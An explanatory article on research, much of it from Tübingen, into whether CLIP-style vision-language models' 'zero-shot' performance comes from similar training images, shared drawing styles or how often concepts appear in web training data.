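# Tübingen studies of zero-shot generalisation and training-data frequency in CLIP-style models

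## What does "zero-shot" mean for a model trained on web data?

CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training), which OpenAI introduced in 2021, trains a model on images and their captions so that a matching image and text receive similar vectors (lists of numbers). The trained model can sort pictures into categories without further training on labelled examples, a use that OpenAI's researchers called "zero-shot". Researchers now use the name CLIP for the training method in general as well as for OpenAI's own models.

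OpenAI trained CLIP on 400 million image-caption pairs from the web, and a training set that large makes a good test score hard to interpret. The model may have learned something general about what objects look like, or the training set may already have contained material much like the test. Between 2023 and 2025, researchers around Matthias Bethge and Wieland Brendel in Tübingen, Germany, ran a series of experiments to find out how much each possibility explains. Their results are hard to interpret partly because "zero-shot" has two meanings, and a model can meet one without meeting the other.

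### How CLIP classifies an image

CLIP consists of two neural networks. The image encoder turns a picture into a vector, and the text encoder turns a caption into a vector of the same length. Training processes image-caption pairs in large batches. In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) used batches of 33,600 pairs. Within each batch, the training program computes the cosine similarity between every image vector and every caption vector. This measures how nearly the two vectors point in the same direction, on a scale from −1 to 1.

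A batch of N pairs gives N × N similarities, and only N of them belong to true pairs. Training adjusts both encoders so that the true pairs score higher and the mismatched ones lower, which is why the method is called contrastive. If s(i, j) is the similarity of image i and caption j, the penalty for image i is

−log [ exp(s(i, i)/τ) / Σⱼ exp(s(i, j)/τ) ]

The sum runs over all captions in the batch. The temperature τ, which the model learns along with its other parameters, sets how sharply the penalty changes with small differences in similarity. The penalty is near zero when the image's own caption scores far higher than the rest. A matching term applies the same penalty to each caption against all the images. The captions serve as labels, so nobody has to label the images separately.

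To use the trained model as a classifier, someone writes a short description of each class, such as "a photo of a tench" (a freshwater fish). The text encoder turns each description into a vector, the image encoder does the same for the picture, and the program picks the description whose vector has the highest cosine similarity to the picture's. The example below has three classes and uses invented scores.

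| Description | Photograph of a tench | Pencil sketch of a tench |
|---|---|---|
| "a photo of a tench" | 0.27 | 0.21 |
| "a photo of a goldfish" | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| "a photo of a great white shark" | 0.18 | 0.16 |

The model correctly labels the photograph "tench" and labels the sketch "goldfish". Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores within each column. To get probabilities, we can put the scores through the same exponential formula as in training. With a temperature of 0.01, the probabilities for the photograph are 88% tench, 12% goldfish and almost zero for shark. We could add a fourth class by writing one more sentence, without further training.

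The wording of the sentence affects the scores, so Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, tried the bare class name, the "a photo of a" form, and an average over 80 phrasings.

### Unseen classes and unseen datasets

The idea of handling a task without examples is older than CLIP. Larochelle, Erhan and Bengio (2008) imagined, in *Zero-Data Learning of New Tasks*, an agent that attempts a problem from a specification, with very few examples or none. They tried this on character recognition and a ranking problem from drug discovery.

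A year later, two groups made the idea strict. In *Zero-shot Learning with Semantic Output Codes*, Palatucci, Pomerleau and colleagues (2009) defined zero-shot learning as learning a classifier that must predict classes omitted from its training set. They tested this on brain scans, and their system could often predict which word a person was thinking about, even when it had no training scans for that word.

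Lampert, Nickisch and Harmeling (2009), in *Learning to detect unseen object classes by between-class attribute transfer*, did something similar for pictures of animals. Their system learned to detect attributes such as shape and colour, and could then identify a new animal from a human-written list of its attributes. They assembled over 30,000 images of 50 kinds of animal, with 85 attributes, and kept the training and test classes disjoint. (As it happens, Lampert and colleagues did this work in Tübingen too, at the Max Planck Institute for Biological Cybernetics.)

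In this older sense, a system that has trained on pictures of zebras cannot show zero-shot recognition of zebras. Researchers broke this rule well before CLIP. *Zero-Shot Learning* (2017), a review co-written by Lampert, reported that some published results were flawed because researchers had pre-trained the systems on the supposedly unseen test classes.

"Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision", the paper that introduced CLIP, explicitly uses "zero-shot" in a broader sense than the older one. It applies the term to generalisation to unseen *datasets*, as a proxy for the unseen tasks of the 2008 paper. On this definition, CLIP is zero-shot on a dataset of dog breeds if it was not trained on that dataset's training images, no matter how many captioned pictures of dogs its web data contained. In its best-known result, which fits this definition, CLIP matched the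 accuracy of the original ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on the ImageNet benchmark without using any of the 1.28 million training images that ResNet-50 was trained on.

CLIP's developers tried to cover as many visual concepts as they could in the training data, and did not claim that the model recognises things absent from it. They collected image-text pairs by searching for 500,000 different words and phrases, with up to 20,000 pairs for each. CLIP still reached only 88% on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits on which very simple methods do better, and they found almost nothing resembling those digits in the training data. They wrote that CLIP does little about the brittleness of deep learning, and tries to get around it by training on data so varied that most tests should resemble something in it.

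The researchers who built CLIP claimed that copies of test images were not inflating its scores. For each of 35 datasets, they ran a duplicate detector, set aside the test images with a near-copy in the training data, and compared accuracy on the remaining "clean" images with accuracy on the full test set. The detector found no overlap in nine datasets, and the median overlap was 2.2%. Accuracy on the full test set exceeded clean accuracy by more than 0.1 percentage points on only seven datasets. The largest gain was 0.6 points, on a set of bird photographs with 12.1% overlap.

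This is decent evidence against plain memorisation of the test, but a duplicate detector does not flag a different sketch of the same fish. The comparison also used a single trained model, so it could not show what CLIP would have learned without the near-copies in its training set. Testing that requires removing those images and retraining the model.

The Tübingen papers test different claims. Udandarao and colleagues ask whether such models are capable of zero-shot generalisation in the older sense of applying knowledge to concepts not seen in training. If they are not, that contradicts a common reading of "zero-shot" but nothing in the CLIP paper. The studies of similar images and of style test whether CLIP is unusually *robust*, meaning that it still performs well when the test pictures differ in kind from ordinary photographs. The CLIP paper did present its models as more robust than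 earlier ones, so these studies dispute a claim it made.

### ImageNet, LAION and the measurement of robustness

Most of the evidence on robustness comes from ImageNet, for years the main benchmark in image recognition. Its standard version has 1,000 classes and about 1.28 million training images, mostly photographs. Researchers later built other test sets that share its classes but change something else, and treated them as out-of-distribution (OOD), meaning different in kind from the training data. The table gives accuracies that Mayilvahanan and colleagues listed in 2023 for two CLIP models with the same architecture. The rows are not comparable with one another because some of the sets use fewer classes.

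| Test set | Contents | OpenAI's CLIP | CLIP trained on LAION-400M |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-Val | the ordinary validation images | 63.4% | 62.9% |
| ImageNet-V2 | a later re-creation of the validation set | 56.0% | 55.1% |
| ImageNet-Sketch | black-and-white sketches | 42.3% | 49.4% |
| ImageNet-R | art, patterns and other renditions of 200 classes | 69.2% | 73.5% |
| ImageNet-A | natural images chosen because a ResNet-50 gets them wrong | 31.4% | 21.6% |
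| ObjectNet | everyday objects with varied backgrounds, rotations and viewpoints | 44.1% | 43.9% |

LAION-400M is an open collection of about 400 million image-caption pairs. The images come from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. The captions are the alt-texts that people attach to images on websites, and they can be very noisy. Outside researchers use LAION-400M because OpenAI never released its own training data. Training on the full set repeatedly would cost too much, so the Tübingen group removed duplicates and close variants using a method Abbas and colleagues published in 2023. The result, LAION-200M, has about 199 million pairs, and a CLIP model trained on it scores less than one point lower on ImageNet-Val than one trained on the full set.

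In the last two columns of the table, the two models are almost level on ordinary ImageNet images, but the LAION model is seven points better on sketches and ten points worse on ImageNet-A. Both training sets come from the web and are similar in size, so something about which images each contains seems to matter a good deal, though we can't identify what it is by comparing only two models.

It also shows why raw accuracy is a poor measure of robustness. A model that improves on ordinary ImageNet images usually improves on the shifted sets as well, simply because it is a better classifier. Researchers therefore use *effective robustness*, the accuracy a model has beyond what its ordinary accuracy would predict. They first fit a curve β through the results of many ImageNet-trained models, giving the expected accuracy on the shifted set for each level of ordinary accuracy. The effective robustness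 of a new model f is then

ρ(f) = (accuracy of f on the shifted set) − β(accuracy of f on ImageNet)

ImageNet-trained models typically score about 12 points lower on ImageNet-V2 than on ImageNet, while OpenAI's CLIP models score about 6 points lower. If both kinds of model had 75% accuracy on ImageNet, the ImageNet-trained model would be expected to score about 63% on ImageNet-V2 and the CLIP model about 69%. The 6-point difference would be the CLIP model's effective robustness.

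The baseline for this measure comes from models trained on ImageNet, and a test set that is out-of-distribution for ImageNet may not be out-of-distribution for a web crawl. For example, sketches are scarce in ImageNet, but nobody had kept them out of LAION.

### The training data as the cause of robustness

By 2022, CLIP's high effective robustness was well established, but its cause was still unclear. CLIP differed from earlier classifiers in several ways at once, so in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) tried to separate five possible causes: the size of the training set, its distribution (what kinds of images it contains), the use of language in training, the use of language prompts at test time, and the contrastive loss. There was already evidence against size, since earlier work had found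 that training on a random fraction of the same data lowers a model's accuracy but doesn't change its effective robustness.

To test whether language improves robustness, they needed the same images with and without captions. They traced 463,622 ImageNet training images to the photo site Flickr and recovered the original titles, descriptions and tags. They then trained a CLIP-style model on the captions and another model on the ordinary class labels. The caption-trained models fell roughly on the same trend line as other ImageNet models, so language had added no robustness. But these models were weak, with the best reaching 31.5% on ImageNet and 2.7% on ImageNet-Sketch, and the argument depends on the trend line holding at that low level.

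They also ran the reverse test, using about 15 million more varied images from Flickr. They trained a model on the images alone, then fine-tuned it on class labels found by searching the captions for class names. The model came close to CLIP's accuracy and showed similar robustness, even though the training involved no language model. Fang and colleagues concluded that the more diverse training distribution was the main cause of CLIP's robustness, and that the other four factors contributed little or nothing. Language helped only indirectly, because captions let people gather varied images without paying anyone to label them.

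"More diverse" can mean several things, however. In *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) point out that either of two things could explain the finding. A wide range of natural photographs may teach a model features that carry over to drawings, or the training set may simply contain a lot of drawings.

### The researchers in Tübingen and their partners

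The papers on this question share many authors. All five people who wrote the 2023 study of similar images, including Bethge and Brendel, also wrote the 2024 study of style, which challenges the earlier conclusion. The group was therefore largely revising its own view. Bethge's group worked with partners in Cambridge and Oxford on the frequency study. Members of both teams then worked on *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks* (2025), which Thaddäus Wiedemer and Yash Sharma led.

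Most of the funding was public. In 2023, Mayilvahanan and colleagues acknowledged funding from the German research ministry, the German Research Foundation and Open Philanthropy. Udandarao and colleagues also listed British public funds, a grant from Meta and a Google fellowship.

### Three explanations to test

Fang's result leaves three properties of the data to examine. The web collection may hold images so similar to the test images that the model barely needs to generalise. It may hold many images in the same style, so that a model tested on a sketch of a tench has trained on sketches of cats and chairs. Or performance may depend on how often a concept appears, such as how many captioned pictures of tench the crawl collected. All three can be true at once, and they are hard to separate. Deleting near-copies of the test sketches also removes some sketches from the training data, and a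 concept with more pictures on the web will probably have more that resemble the test images.

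## Does CLIP do well because it has already seen similar images?

CLIP may do well on sketches because its training data contains many sketches. LAION-400M even includes some of the drawings in ImageNet-Sketch. The Tübingen group tested this explanation twice and got results that seem to conflict. In 2023, Mayilvahanan and colleagues removed the training images most similar to the test images, retrained CLIP, and found that it lost little accuracy. In 2024, the group trained CLIP only on natural images, and its accuracy on drawings and paintings fell by more than half.

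### Measuring similarity to a test set

To measure how alike two images are, the researchers ran both through the image encoder of an existing CLIP model and took the cosine similarity s of the two vectors. They called this *perceptual similarity*, because images that score high tend to share both content and style. For a test image tᵢ, the nearest-neighbour similarity to a training set D is the highest score that any training image x reaches:

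sᵢ(D) = max s(tᵢ, x), over all x in D

The *similarity gap* between D and a test set T collects these values for every test image:

S(D, T) = { sᵢ(D) : tᵢ in T }

Despite its name, the similarity gap is a list of similarities, so higher values mean that the training set has closer matches to the test set. LAION-400M contains a closer match than ImageNet does for 98% of the images in ImageNet-Sketch, but for only 17% of the ImageNet validation images.

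CLIP's accuracy rises with this similarity. A LAION-trained model correctly classified 35% of the sketches whose nearest neighbour had a similarity of 0.38, and 69% of those whose nearest neighbour was practically a copy, with a similarity near 1. But this is only a correlation. A clean drawing of a common object probably has more lookalikes on the web and is also easier to recognise.

The copies themselves are too few to affect CLIP's accuracy much. Mayilvahanan and colleagues found near-duplicates in LAION-400M for 1,553 of the 50,889 test sketches, or 3.1%. If CLIP got all of those wrong, its accuracy would fall by about three points at most. The true number of copies may be higher, since such detectors miss altered ones. In *Data Leakage in Visual Datasets*, Ramos, Ramos and Garcia (2025) tested a similar threshold on images they had flipped, rotated, cropped or recoloured. It caught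 every unaltered copy but only 16% of the altered ones. They also audited seven popular datasets, including LAION-400M, and found that identical images mostly made up less than 3% of a test set and near-identical ones up to 7%.

To test whether similar training images cause CLIP's high accuracy, the Tübingen group deleted images and retrained the model. They first made large cuts, removing 50, 100 or 150 million images from LAION-200M. Accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch fell much faster when they removed the images most similar to the test set than when they removed images at random. They could also discard the half of LAION-200M least similar to six ImageNet test sets without lowering average accuracy on those sets. Similar images clearly help, but even a cut of 50 million removes many images that aren't close matches, so these experiments don't show how much the close matches contribute.

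### Deleting the closest matches

The main experiment of 2023 used ImageNet to decide what counts as too similar. Mayilvahanan and colleagues proceeded as follows:

1. They added the ImageNet training images to LAION-200M, with captions such as "a photo of a tench".
2. For each test image, they found the similarity of its nearest neighbour in ImageNet and used that value as a cutoff.
3. They deleted every LAION image whose similarity to that test image exceeded the cutoff.
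4. They trained a new CLIP model from scratch on what remained.

Suppose the ImageNet picture closest to a sketch of a tench has a similarity of 0.6 to it (an invented number). The procedure deletes every LAION image that scores above 0.6 against that sketch. After this is repeated for every sketch, the pruned collection has the same similarity gap to ImageNet-Sketch as ImageNet does. If close matches were the main reason for CLIP's advantage over ImageNet-trained models, most of the advantage should disappear.

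All the models in the table use ViT-B/32, a fairly small image encoder.

| Training data | LAION images deleted | ImageNet-Val | ImageNet-Sketch | ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-200M plus ImageNet | none | 68.66% | 50.21% | 72.90% |
| pruned against ImageNet-Sketch | 8.3 million | 68.34% | 44.78% | 69.35% |
| pruned against ImageNet-R | 5.7 million | 68.71% | 46.92% | 69.48% |
| pruned against all six test sets | 12.4 million | 68.05% | 44.12% | 67.88% |

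Deleting 8.3 million training images, about 160 for every test sketch, lowered CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch by 5.4 points. An ImageNet-trained model with the same accuracy on ordinary ImageNet images would be expected to reach only about 14% on the sketches, some 30 points below the pruned CLIP model. When the researchers left ImageNet out of CLIP's training data, pruning lowered accuracy on the sketches by about the same amount, from 48.61% to 43.22%, so adding ImageNet was not responsible for the result.

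This result favoured CLIP. Later authors sometimes cite the paper only for the correlation, which gives the opposite impression. For example, *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?* (Teterwak, Saito and colleagues, 2024) credits it with the "Image Similarity Hypothesis", the idea that CLIP does well on a test image because its training data contained very similar ones. The retraining experiment was evidence against this being the main explanation.

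Teterwak and colleagues also tested this hypothesis, using CLIP models with further training on labelled images, and found that an image's similarity to its nearest LAION image predicted accuracy only weakly. A much better predictor was how closely the original model had matched the image to its correct label. But CLIP uses that same score to classify, so the score measures how well the model learned an image without explaining why.

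The pruning experiment also has weaknesses. It relied on a CLIP model to judge similarity, and the researchers could not guarantee that they had removed every close match. When they recomputed the ImageNet similarities with a much larger CLIP model, the new values for ImageNet-Sketch had a correlation of 0.87 with the old ones. Matching the similarity gap also controls only the single nearest neighbour of each test image. The pruned LAION collection still had about 8.9 million images just under the cutoff for ImageNet-Sketch, compared with about 131,000 in ImageNet.

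A more serious problem is that many sketches remained. Mayilvahanan and colleagues acknowledged this in 2023 and said they did not claim to have measured CLIP's true out-of-distribution performance. They would have had to remove every sketch to do that, and they were unsure whether to count borderline cases, such as a tattoo or a small drawing on an object in a photograph.

### Separating renditions from natural images

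In 2024, Mayilvahanan and colleagues distinguished two ways in which training data can spoil a test. With *sample contamination*, the training set contains copies or near-copies of particular test images. With *domain contamination*, it contains images, whatever their subject, in the same style as the test images.

The researchers classed images as natural if they kept fine-grained texture, and as renditions if their texture was flat or simplified, as in most sketches, paintings and clip art. They put mixed and unclear cases, such as tattoos on a clearly visible arm or back, in a third class called "ambiguous".

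One of the paper's authors labelled 19,000 random LAION images by hand, at 750 to 1,000 an hour. Two others relabelled 3,000 of these, and the majority label matched the original for 93%. That is good agreement, although all three annotators were authors and worked from the same handbook.

They used 13,000 of the labelled images to train classifiers that could sort the rest of LAION-200M. Since a few stray sketches could undermine the experiment, they set the classifiers to 98% precision, meaning that 98% of the validation images accepted as natural (or as renditions) really were. At this setting, the classifiers rejected most of the images they should have accepted, and the one for natural images found only 41% of them. The sorting produced two new training sets, LAION-Natural with about 57 million images and LAION-Rendition with about 16 million, and left almost two-thirds of LAION-200M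 in neither.

They also ran the classifiers on the pruned data from 2023. After pruning against all six test sets, at least 6.4% of the remaining images were renditions, or more than 11 million. The share in LAION-200M before pruning was at least 7.9%, so most of the renditions had survived. The share in ImageNet was at least 0.4%.

The test sets needed cleaning too. ImageNet-R, which should contain only renditions, included photographs and many borderline images. Filtering with the strict classifier cut it from 30,000 images to 15,847.

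### Training without renditions

Mayilvahanan and colleagues then trained CLIP on LAION-Natural and compared it with models trained on equally large datasets that included renditions. The accuracies below are averages over the cleaned tests, which include the ImageNet sets and DomainNet, a collection of images of 345 kinds of object in six styles, from photographs to quick doodles.

| Training set (about 57 million images each) | Natural tests | Rendition tests |
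|---|---|---|
| LAION-Natural | 39.72% | 17.81% |
| random sample of LAION-200M | 36.99% | 39.58% |
| LAION-Natural with 13 million images swapped for renditions | 38.97% | 40.78% |
| LAION-Natural with 16 million images swapped for renditions | 38.58% | 42.07% |

The model trained without renditions was less than half as accurate on renditions as the model trained on the random sample. It did slightly better than the others on natural images, so it was not a worse model in general. Its effective robustness on renditions also dropped close to that of ImageNet-trained models. The researchers concluded that training on web-scale data creates only an "illusion" of out-of-distribution generalisation.

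Natural images did help with renditions, since an accuracy of 17.81% is far above chance on tests with hundreds of classes. In another experiment, the researchers gradually added renditions to sets of natural images of different sizes. The models that started with more natural images needed far fewer renditions to reach the same accuracy. CLIP can learn something about drawings from photographs, but much less efficiently than from other drawings.

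The "illusion" also applies only to style. On ImageNet-A, ImageNet-V2 and ObjectNet, which contain natural images, the model trained on LAION-Natural was about as robust as one trained on ordinary LAION data. So renditions in the training data can't explain CLIP's robustness to unusual viewpoints and backgrounds.

### How both results can be true

For a test sketch of a tench, the 2023 experiment removed the closest matches from the training data but kept photographs of tench and millions of renditions of other things. The 2024 experiment removed those renditions too. The results are compatible if CLIP can combine what it learns about tench from photographs with what it learns about sketching from other sketches, and does much worse with only the photographs. Mayilvahanan and colleagues raised this possibility in 2023, when they asked whether sketches of cats and photographs of dogs might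 be enough for a model to recognise sketches of dogs.

In *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues in Freiburg (2025) tested a question very close to this one. They trained CLIP models on natural images of all the test objects, varied which other images they added, and then tested every model on the same sketches.

| Added to the natural images | Accuracy on the test sketches |
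|---|---|
| nothing | 19.5% |
| other styles, but no sketches | 30.1% |
| other styles, and sketches of objects that are not in the test | 36.9% |
| other styles, and sketches that include the tested objects | 44.3% |

The model trained on natural images reached 44% of the best score in the table. This is close to the 2024 Tübingen result, where the model trained on LAION-Natural reached 45% of the random sample's score, even though the training sets were very different. The third row resembles the 2023 experiment because the training data included sketches, but no sketches of the tested objects. That model reached 83% of the best score. Kempf and colleagues suggest that this kind of combination is why pruning did so little damage. The match isn't perfect, because the 2023 procedure removed only sketches above the similarity cutoff and may have left less similar sketches of the same objects.

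In the second row, training on clip art, paintings and other styles raised accuracy on sketches by more than ten points, although no sketches were deliberately added. This suggests that a model trained on several styles can generalise to a new one to some extent, which the Tübingen experiments could not show.

Accuracy fell to 28.1%, slightly below the score with no sketches, when the added sketches showed objects that were among the possible answers but never the correct one. The model may have learned to label any sketch as one of those objects. On DomainNet's quick doodles, a model trained on doodles of some objects correctly classified 50.7% of doodles of those objects and 1.7% of doodles of the rest, even though it had trained on the rest in other styles.

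These experiments were small, with base datasets of about half a million to ten million images. Kempf and colleagues lacked the computing power to repeat them at LAION's scale.

### How far the 2024 result extends

The 2024 comparison did not completely isolate the effect of style. Mayilvahanan and colleagues drew all their training sets from LAION-200M, which still contained the close matches they had pruned in 2023. The random and mixed sets could therefore include both close matches to test images and other renditions, while LAION-Natural had very few of either. The loss of more than half the accuracy combines the effects of removing both. The close matches probably account for the smaller part, since pruning them in the 2023 experiment reduced CLIP's accuracy on sketches by only about a tenth.

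The study also did not control which objects appeared in LAION-Natural and LAION-Rendition. If the classifier had removed most pictures of some test objects, accuracy would have fallen for a reason other than style. This is unlikely to be the main cause, because scores on natural images stayed steady and many of the tests share the same ImageNet classes.

The effect of scale is harder to settle. The experiments used one model size, one pair of domains and at most 57 million images, about a seventh of LAION-400M. As the training set grew from 4 million to 57 million images, the model trained on natural images stayed at around 0.4 times its counterpart's accuracy on most rendition tests. The researchers saw no sign that this would change with more data, and they cited earlier work, including that of Fang and colleagues, to argue that it should hold for other architectures. A steady ratio over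 this fourteenfold range is good evidence that the gap would persist, but it does not rule out a change with billions of natural images.

Because retraining at that scale is so expensive, Son, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild*, tried to make an already trained CLIP model unlearn DomainNet's styles. They continued training it on ordinary captioned images, while also training it to represent DomainNet pictures so that a classifier could not tell the representations from random noise. Accuracy on DomainNet's sketches fell from 57.9% to 45.5%. On ImageNet-Sketch it fell only from 32.3% to 30.7%, a smaller proportional loss than on ordinary ImageNet images (54.2% to 48.8%). The procedure seems to have harmed the model's performance on DomainNet more than its performance on sketches in general, so the result is weak evidence about style.

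Another approach is to look for tests that even a web crawl does not cover. In *LAION-C* (2025), Li, Klein and colleagues, including Brendel and Roland Zimmermann from the 2024 study, accepted that web data overlaps with the older benchmarks. They distorted ImageNet photographs in six artificial ways that should be very rare online, such as rebuilding the picture as a mosaic of other pictures or covering it with stickers. They then tested 58 vision models on the distorted images, along with 19 people in a laboratory.

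The best models roughly matched the best human observer on three of the distortions and clearly beat the best human on the other three. Li and colleagues took this as a sign that the best models have become better at handling unexpected input, not just distortions that were in their training data. Their evidence that the distortions are new to the models is indirect, based partly on how hard they are for the models. The test is also easier than recognising a drawing in one respect, because a photograph covered in stickers still shows patches of real fur or metal, while a pencil sketch has no natural texture. The models probably use the photograph's background too.

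## How does accuracy depend on how often a concept appears in the training data?

The web has far more captioned pictures of dogs than of tench, and CLIP may recognise dogs better for that reason alone. Udandarao and colleagues counted how often 4,029 concepts appear in five training sets and compared the counts with the performance of models trained on those sets. They found a *log-linear trend*: each time the number of examples of a concept grows tenfold, accuracy on that concept rises by roughly the same number of points. The trend appears in nearly every setting they tried. Whether frequency causes the rise in accuracy is less certain than their subtitle suggests ("Pretraining Concept Frequency Determines Multimodal Model Performance").

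### Counting the examples

The concepts come from 27 test sets: 17 for classification, two for retrieval (matching images with captions) and eight for image generation. They are the class names in the classification sets and nouns from the captions or prompts in the others. The researchers tested 10 CLIP models and 24 models that generate images from text. The CLIP models' training sets ranged from CC-3M, with about 3 million image-caption pairs, to LAION-400M.

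For each concept and training set, the counting had three steps:

1. Software reduced the words of every caption to their dictionary forms and built an index of the pairs in which each word occurs. For a concept of several words, the search kept the captions containing all of them, so "a snake we saw last night" would count towards "night snake".
2. An image tagger called RAM++ estimated the probability that each picture shows each concept. The researchers counted the concept as present if the probability was at least 0.7.
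3. They kept only the pairs found by both searches. The number of these pairs is the *concept frequency*.

The strict threshold of 0.7 avoids false examples but misses some real ones. Requiring a match in both image and caption makes sense because web captions often describe something else. The image and caption had no concept in common in 5% of LAION-400M pairs and 36% of pairs in YFCC-15M, a set from Flickr. The trend doesn't seem to result from the choice of method, since it also appeared with lower thresholds and with counts from captions or images alone.

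Concept frequencies have a *long tail*. A few concepts are very common, while over two-thirds appear at almost negligible rates. Largely the same concepts are rare in all four CLIP training sets, with correlations of 0.63 to 0.97 between their concept frequencies. Another web crawl of the same kind would therefore do little to even out the frequencies.

### What "exponential data" means

We can write the trend as

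accuracy = a + b log₁₀(frequency)

Here a is the expected accuracy with one example, and b is the number of points gained from a tenfold increase in examples. The table gives average accuracy for three of the models, with concepts grouped by frequency.

| Training set and image encoder | 0 examples | 1–10 | 10–100 | 100–1,000 | 1,000–10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC-3M, ResNet-50 | 5.1% | 13.9% | 20.2% | 32.9% | 44.3% |
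| LAION-400M, ViT-B/32 | 47.4% | 46.4% | 50.5% | 56.0% | 65.0% |
| LAION-400M, ViT-L/14 | 60.4% | 58.9% | 62.4% | 67.6% | 76.7% |

The ViT-B/32 model gains 18.6 points from the second column of figures to the last, or about 6 points for each of the three tenfold steps. A straight line fitted to its four non-zero groups has a ≈ 42 and b ≈ 6.1, which gives an accuracy of about 54% for a concept with 100 examples, 60% for one with 1,000 and 66% for one with 10,000. Going from 54% to 60% therefore takes 900 extra examples, and going from 60% to 66% takes another 9,000.

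Udandarao and colleagues describe this pattern as models needing exponentially more data for linear improvements. On this line, doubling the examples adds about 1.8 points whether we start from 50 or from 5,000, so each additional picture adds less than the one before. The formula has no upper limit, but accuracy can't pass 100%, so the line must flatten eventually. The ViT-B/32 model's accuracy doesn't flatten in the range above, where its gains grow from 4.1 points to 5.4 and then 9.0. The practical limit is more likely to be the supply of pictures.

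Accuracy drops slightly at very high frequencies for the models trained on CC-3M and a similar set of 12 million pairs. The researchers suspect that many of the most frequent concepts are ambiguous words, such as "watch" and "fly", or broad categories such as "dog".

### Concepts with a count of zero

Only concepts with a count of zero could test zero-shot recognition in the older sense, where the model has had no examples. Udandarao and colleagues left these concepts out of the main graphs because the counts are noisy, and reported them in an appendix. They describe accuracy on these concepts as significantly lower than on the others. This is true for CC-3M, where the ResNet-50 model scored 5.1%, but both LAION models in the table did slightly better on zero-count concepts than on those with 1 to 10 examples.

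Counting errors probably explain part of this. In a collection of 400 million pairs, a concept could have dozens of pictures that the tagger missed or that people captioned under another name. CC-3M is more than 100 times smaller, so a concept with a count of zero there is more likely to be truly absent. Its creators also removed proper nouns from the captions, which would leave many models of car and aircraft without any examples.

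Real generalisation is also possible. The red-necked grebe has a count of zero in LAION-400M, but a model could learn what grebes look like from other grebes and what "red-necked" means from other birds. The larger ViT-L/14 model beats ViT-B/32 by 13 points on zero-count concepts. This fits both explanations, because the larger model might generalise better or make better use of examples that the count missed. To separate the two explanations, someone would have to search the training data by hand for a sample of these concepts, or remove every example of them and retrain the model.

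### Two controls

Udandarao and colleagues tested whether the trend was just an effect of similar images. They used the pruning method from the 2023 Tübingen study to remove 50 million images from LAION-200M, then trained a new ViT-B/32 model on the remaining 150 million. Accuracy fell, but the log-linear trend remained.

The researchers say in the main text that they removed the training images most similar to the test sets, but in the appendix they say they chose these images by similarity to ImageNet-Val alone. This control may therefore have left in close matches to the other 16 classification sets, including the specialised sets of birds, cars and aircraft.

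For the other control, they used models trained on SynthCI-30M, a set of 30 million artificial images and captions with a deliberately different mix of concepts. The trend also held for these models. This control is useful because a concept's frequency in an artificial dataset need not match its popularity on the web. However, an image generator trained on web pictures probably draws common things better than rare ones, so popularity could still affect the quality of the examples.

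### The "Let It Wag!" test

The researchers also built a test set of rare concepts called "Let It Wag!". It has 130,000 web images of 290 concepts among the least frequent in LAION-400M, with a median count of about 98. They checked the labels by hand and searched for images from after January 2023 to limit overlap with the training data. All 40 CLIP models they tested did worse on this set than on ImageNet. The table shows five of them.

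| Training set | Image encoder | ImageNet | "Let It Wag!" | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's own | ViT-L/14 | 75.5% | 45.3% | 30.2 |
| LAION-400M | ViT-B/16 | 67.0% | 39.1% | 27.9 |
| LAION-2B (about 2 billion pairs) | ViT-B/32 | 66.6% | 41.8% | 24.8 |
| LAION-2B | ViT-bigG/14 | 80.1% | 63.5% | 16.6 |
| DataComp-DFN (a filtered web collection) | ViT-H/14 | 83.4% | 71.9% | 11.5 |

In the text, Udandarao and colleagues report that accuracy is up to 20 points lower on "Let It Wag!" than on ImageNet, but their full results show gaps from 11.5 to 36.8 points, with 26 of the 40 models above 20. The gap tends to narrow as models get larger. Among the high-capacity models, each extra point on ImageNet goes with about 1.6 extra points on "Let It Wag!", though this may be partly because scores near 80% on ImageNet have less room to rise.

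Rarity is only one reason this test is hard. Many of the 290 concepts are species of bird or models of aircraft, such as Cassin's finch and the Airbus A310, which are difficult to tell apart even with plenty of examples. Others, such as ladles and Scottish terriers, may not be rare, because LAION-400M probably has many more pictures of them than the counting method found.

### Does frequency determine accuracy?

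The group's earlier workshop paper had a more cautious title, *Pre-Training Concept Frequency Is Predictive of CLIP Zero-Shot Performance* (2024), and "predictive" fits the evidence better than the later title's "determines". The main analysis compares different concepts in the same model rather than changing one concept's frequency while keeping everything else the same, so common concepts might score higher because they are easier to recognise or have clearer names. The graphs also show averages over groups of concepts, which can follow a smooth line even when individual concepts vary widely, so frequency may be a poor guide to accuracy on any single concept.

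Accuracy also depends on the size of the model and the rest of its training data. With only 1 to 10 counted examples of a concept, the ViT-L/14 model trained on LAION-400M is more accurate than the CC-3M model with thousands. On these concepts, it also scores 12.5 points higher than ViT-B/32, a gain that would require about 100 times as many examples on the ViT-B/32 trend line.

The evidence for image generators is weaker than for CLIP. The main results use an automatic score for how attractive the pictures are, which is a poor measure of whether they show the right thing. The researchers also measured how well each picture matched its prompt, but they used a CLIP model to do it, and CLIP may be worse at judging rare concepts. Existing human ratings gave inconsistent trends, so the researchers had six volunteers compare Stable Diffusion portraits of 360 public figures with real photographs.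 The portraits were more accurate for people whose names appeared more often in the training captions, again with a log-linear trend, which supports the main claim but only for faces.

At about the same time, Parashar, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *The Neglected Tails in Vision-Language Models*, found a similar relation by counting differently. They searched only the captions, but used language models to list synonyms for each concept and to discard false matches, such as "tiger shark" for "tiger". A ViT-B/32 model trained on LAION-400M averaged 52.5% accuracy on the rarest fifth of classes in nine test sets, and 65.7% on the rest.

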